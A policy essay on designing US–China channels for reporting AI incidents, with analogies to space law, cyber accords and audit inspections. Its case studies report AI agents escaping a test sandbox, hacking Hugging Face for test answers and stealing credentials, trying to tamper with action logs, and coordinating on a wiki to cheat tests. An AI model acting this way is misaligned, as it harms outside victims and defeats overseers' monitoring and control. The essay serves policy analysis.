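Space law is stricter, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the rule. In the early 1960s the Soviet government wanted to reserve space for states. The United States had recently launched Telstar, a satellite owned by AT&T, and wanted to allow companies to operate there too. Under the compromise in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, companies may operate in space, but their governments bear international responsibility for what they do. Each government must also give its companies "authorization and continuing supervision". A 1972 convention added that a launching state must pay for damage its space object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless.

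Washington carries this out mainly by licensing launches and requiring companies to insure against claims. But companies can still launch without permission. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The company later paid $900,000 to settle with the commission. Under the treaty, the United States was responsible for the satellites even though it had forbidden the company to launch them.

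The same rule for AI would spare China an argument about attribution and give Washington a strong reason to supervise its developers. The small number of developers would make supervision easier. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student's runner-up essay in a contest, estimates that perhaps two dozen organizations in the two countries work at the true frontier.

But rockets are easy to see and a state can register what they carry, whereas millions of people use frontier models. If a gang in a third country used an altered version of an open Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the rule would have to specify whether China or the gang's own government was responsible. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept responsibility for everything strangers do with its companies' products.

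A narrower version is more realistic. Each government could answer for what developers on its territory do with their own models, including tests of unreleased ones, but not for what customers or downloaders do. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would also give each government a reason to report fewer accidents under the incident-notice promise, because it would have to pay for every one it admitted. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that a notice is not an admission of fault, and that hiding an incident would count against the government that hid it.

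### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and intended the agents built on these models to stay in an isolated environment. The agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in. They collected passwords and other credentials and copied four private collections of code. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI describes the break-in as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended route to a good score.

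| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI found that an intruder had taken over an internal software service, and shut it down | OpenAI's security staff; testing resumed two days later |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion but not its source |
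| July 16 | Hugging Face published a notice | The public, without the name of the attacker |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | Neither company saw the connection |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigated a new alert and contacted Hugging Face again | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its part in the attack | Everyone |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an attack by an autonomous system that took more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but could not tell whether the system ran on a closed model with its safeguards broken or on an open model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about the attack. The FBI would have been looking for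 an unknown intruder at that point.

The two companies found the answer by comparing their findings. OpenAI's staff came across Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an attacker had taken them. It had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

It is less clear when the US government found out. Two days after the announcement, the FBI would not tell Combs whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities (*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). On the same day, a White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with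 law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. None of these accounts gives a date for the first contact.

### If the victim had been Chinese

Suppose the agents had looked for their answers on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-hosting site in China, and everything else had happened on the same dates. Alibaba would have noticed the intrusion by about July 13, and Chinese rules would have required it to tell the authorities within hours. For most of the following week, officials in Beijing would have known about an attack by an advanced AI system while OpenAI did not know it was responsible. If Alibaba's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, as Hugging Face did, Beijing would also have had an American suspect.

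The incident channel did not exist in July. If it had, and Beijing had used it on July 16, the American official who answered could only have said that he knew nothing, which would have been true but hard to believe. Asking would still have been useful, because OpenAI already had the relevant records and a server name would have told its staff where to look. A promise to answer questions might have led to the cause several days sooner than a promise to send notices.

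The United States could not have sent an accurate notice before July 20, nine days after the agents got in, unless Beijing had asked first. Meeting even that date would have depended on OpenAI telling the government immediately, which no federal law required. California's law would not have helped either because, as KQED explains, it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Exchanging information would also have been slower. OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies that already did business with each other. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and its lawyers would probably have wanted advice from the US government before it sent technical details to Alibaba. Alibaba might have needed the Chinese government's permission to send its records to an American company.

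A first notice could have included the dates, the systems affected, the credentials to replace and confirmation that OpenAI had stopped the test, but not an explanation of why the agents behaved as they did. METR, which later examined the incident, accepts that a full investigation of such behavior may take weeks or months, though a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder.

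Beijing would have had good reason to suspect espionage, because the intruder stole credentials and copied private code, as a spy would. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that people would call the same conduct by a foreign state "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI would have added to the suspicion.

Some evidence would have pointed to an accident. The agents were looking for test answers, and on July 19 agents in the same kind of test attacked OpenAI's own systems, which a government spying on China would have had no reason to want. But OpenAI holds the best evidence of intent, which is the instructions it gave and the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to tamper with the record of their actions. It says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its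 monitors use, but Chinese investigators would have had to take its word for that.

Outside investigators could have helped only a little. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was based on six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which covered about a week of events and left out the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told her that such groups rely on the companies they investigate for future access. Beijing would hardly have accepted American investigators chosen by an American company as neutral.

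A government that had ordered an attack could falsely blame a runaway agent, and its first notice might look the same as an honest one. Beijing would learn more from what happened next. OpenAI stopped all use of the unreleased model on July 25, which a state would be reluctant to do if it valued the model as a weapon. If earlier notices had proved accurate, a new one would also be somewhat more credible, which is a reason to use the channel for small incidents.

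Under the law on attribution, the break-in would not have been an act of the United States, because OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes. China could have argued more plausibly that Washington had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In July the US government could have replied that it had no warning, but that reply is weaker now. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the state attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and then would not give details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has been transparent and has notified the affected organizations. Whoever is right, a government that knows about these incidents and still does not require companies to report them would have trouble showing that it was vigilant.

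### The German website

Something close to the imaginary case has already happened in Germany. For about two months in spring 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out.

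OpenAI confirmed the incident only in September, after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

The European Commission then confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI, but did not say when. According to Nolan, European law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most serious ones. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. On this evidence, a foreign regulator with a legal right to a report got more information from OpenAI than American legislators without one, though the report may have arrived late.

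### Designs for the incident channel

The governments announced the incident channel in September without settling who would answer it. Three proposals differ in what they would put there.

| | Hotline | Notification channel | Standing dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Ruhl | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
| Model | US–Soviet agreements of 1963 and 1971 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, among others | Regular US–China talks on safety at sea |
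| Who takes part | National leaders and the armed forces | Civilian agencies | Civilian and military officials, with industry in subgroups |
| What it handles | Civilian and military AI incidents, and possibly advance notice of large training runs | Urgent technical facts, without assigning blame | Definitions, notices and reviews after an incident |

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests that the two countries could set up a new hotline or agree to use existing ones for AI. He notes that Biden's executive order already required American companies to report major training runs to their own government. Without that order, Washington would now have less information to share with Beijing.

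In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh doubt that the existing lines would be adequate. Calls on the military line require 48 hours' notice, and the people at either end may not understand a technical report. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh therefore want a voluntary channel that civilian agencies would use routinely. The State Department would run the American end with technical help from CAISI, and the Foreign Ministry would run the Chinese end with the internet regulator.

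However, their definition of an incident covers only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, so Washington could have argued in good faith that a break-in at ModelScope did not qualify. They would also leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. That makes sense once both sides know what happened, but Beijing would not have known in the first week of the imaginary case.

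Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* handles this stage better because it includes consultation and review after an incident. Company engineers in the subgroups could answer questions that diplomats cannot. But the proposed dialogue is modeled on maritime talks that China canceled after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and those talks did not resume until 2024. China could cancel the meetings of any dialogue that depends on them in the same way.

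Emergency contacts like those Xiao recommends could work alongside a review group, since they can remain available when a meeting is cancelled. The agreement could let either side ask about an unexplained incident as well as report a known one. A 2013 arrangement set a precedent by letting the United States and Russia use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to ask about suspicious cyber activity.

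The best model for notices about private companies may be the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which none of the three proposals discusses. Governments agreed to it after the Chernobyl accident, and both China and the United States joined. They must notify one another of any nuclear accident that might spread radiation across a border, whether the facility belongs to the state or to a company under its jurisdiction. States first report the time, place and nature of the accident, and can report the cause later. In 2011 Japan sent information about Fukushima, a privately owned plant, to the International Atomic Energy Agency within hours. Governments can do this because they require plant operators to report emergencies to them very quickly, which the US government does not yet require of AI developers.

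### The 2015 accord on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The accord did not cover ordinary espionage between governments. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before, and the Obama administration was threatening sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

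The security company FireEye studied 262 break-ins that it attributed to groups based in China, and reported in 2016 that the monthly number had fallen from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption at the time, and both efforts could have reduced unauthorized hacking. FireEye also could count only the break-ins it detected. The accord and the threats that preceded it probably contributed to the fall, but the figures do not show by how much.

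The lull did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two employees of a Tianjin company with stealing business secrets around the world in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor, showed private firms competing for hacking work. According to an American indictment, i-Soon charged the security ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. It sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a government buyer.

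If a ministry orders an intrusion from a contractor, the intrusion is the state's act under Article 8. If the contractor breaks in first and sells the results later, the intrusion is harder to classify, and outsiders can rarely tell which of the two happened. An AI agreement that covered only what a government does or knowingly supports would leave the same loophole for contractors that use AI agents.

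Victims and their security firms measured compliance with the accord, and neither government had to let inspectors in. The same method would work for many AI incidents, as it did at Hugging Face, but it cannot establish who gave the orders.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

Beijing has also let American inspectors read private companies' papers. The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created after accounting scandals in the early 2000s to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Before that, China refused for years to let the board inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because, it said, their files might contain state secrets.

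A 2020 law changed the incentives by barring companies from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In August 2022 the board signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete, unredacted files, and interview staff. Chinese officials took part in arranging the access, and inspectors could view some sensitive information but not copy it.

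More than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed, which is some evidence that the inspectors saw the real files. But before China signed, five large state-owned companies had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which reduced the number of sensitive files the inspectors could reach.

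China was therefore willing to negotiate over secrecy when its companies stood to lose a market they valued. Washington has no equally strong threat over AI incident records, since Moonshot and DeepSeek do not depend on an American stock exchange, though they want American chips. The protocol was also one-sided, in that China did not ask to inspect American auditors. With AI, it would surely want to see OpenAI's records if Americans could see DeepSeek's. AI accident records may also reveal how a developer trains its models, whereas an auditor's file describes a company's accounts.

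### Finding out about a breach

*AI Dialogue with China*, published before the Beijing summit by the free-market think tank R Street, argues that Washington should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreements. Its main example is the Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI program that broke an agreement would look the same from outside as one that complied, so the country that cheated would pull ahead while the other held itself back.

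This is a serious objection to limits on AI capabilities, but a notice imposes no limits. A country can report an accident without slowing down, and it would not get a better model by hiding one. R Street itself favors crisis channels and praises the Cold War hotline. Leaving the agreement would also bring little advantage, because the other side could stop sending notices.

A notification channel for incidents at companies can't be relied on to enforce itself. China Focus calls a channel for AI in military command systems "self-enforcing" because both countries are vulnerable to an accident. At a company, however, the developer may want to avoid embarrassment, and an intelligence service may want to keep a newly discovered flaw for itself. One country could also stay silent about its own accidents while learning from the other's notices. Limiting the first notice to what the victim needs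 would reduce what such a country could gain.

Trade secrets give companies a legitimate reason to withhold some details. OpenAI's technical report refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1". If that company were Chinese, Beijing could not learn this from the report, so a confidential notice would have to be more specific than a public one. Inspectors stationed in AI companies could check whether reports were complete. The Soviet inspectors at Magna had to stay outside the plant, but an inspector looking for hidden incidents would need to read the developer's internal records. Neither government is likely to let the other's officials do that. Each could station inspectors at its own country's developers and vouch for the results, but the other side would then be trusting a government instead of a company.

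Employees are often the first to know about an incident. OpenAI staff confirmed the German incident to Reuters, and some American state laws protect employees who report dangers to the authorities. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign reporter about an accident at a sensitive company could face prosecution under the country's broad laws on espionage and state secrets. Americans would therefore probably hear less about Chinese incidents than the Chinese hear about American ones. KQED reported that by July 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their controls. The Chinese developers might have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or kept them quiet.

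A country may be able to detect a broken promise to notify, because an incident that affects it usually leaves traces on computers that its own investigators can examine. The Nightingale researchers reconstructed two months of activity on DseWiki without access to OpenAI. If Beijing found an American agent on a Chinese network and never received notice, it could ask why. Accidents that stay inside a company would remain hidden, but the promise does not cover most of those.

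### The three promises after something goes wrong

Responsibility under the nuclear-control promise is simple because the armed forces are an organ of the state. A government could not excuse a launch by blaming its software supplier. But the other side could hardly discover that commanders had begun leaving decisions to a model. Spies or defectors might report it, but otherwise the evidence might come only after a disaster. Each government would keep this promise mainly because it does not want to lose control of its own weapons.

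The incident-notice promise has to distinguish a government that did not know about an incident from one that knew and did not report it. In the ModelScope case, silence until July 20 would have been consistent with the promise, but silence on July 30 would have broken it. A fixed deadline that starts when the government learns of an incident would catch a government that withholds what it knows, but it would also reward a government for remaining ignorant. Each side would therefore also need to promise to require its developers to report incidents to it. The other side could easily check whether that requirement exists, because laws are public.

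The access promise could be a guarantee that dangerous models will never reach criminals, or a commitment to take reasonable steps to prevent it, as under due diligence. Each government would break the guarantee the first time a thief copied a closed model's weights from one of its developers. Under the second reading, a theft is not a breach if the developer met an agreed standard of security. Only the second is a promise that either government could keep, but it is harder to check. Even if an American victim established that criminals had used weights stolen from a Chinese developer, the attack would not show whether the developer had guarded them properly. Open-weight models would require little investigation, because the download page usually shows who published them and when.
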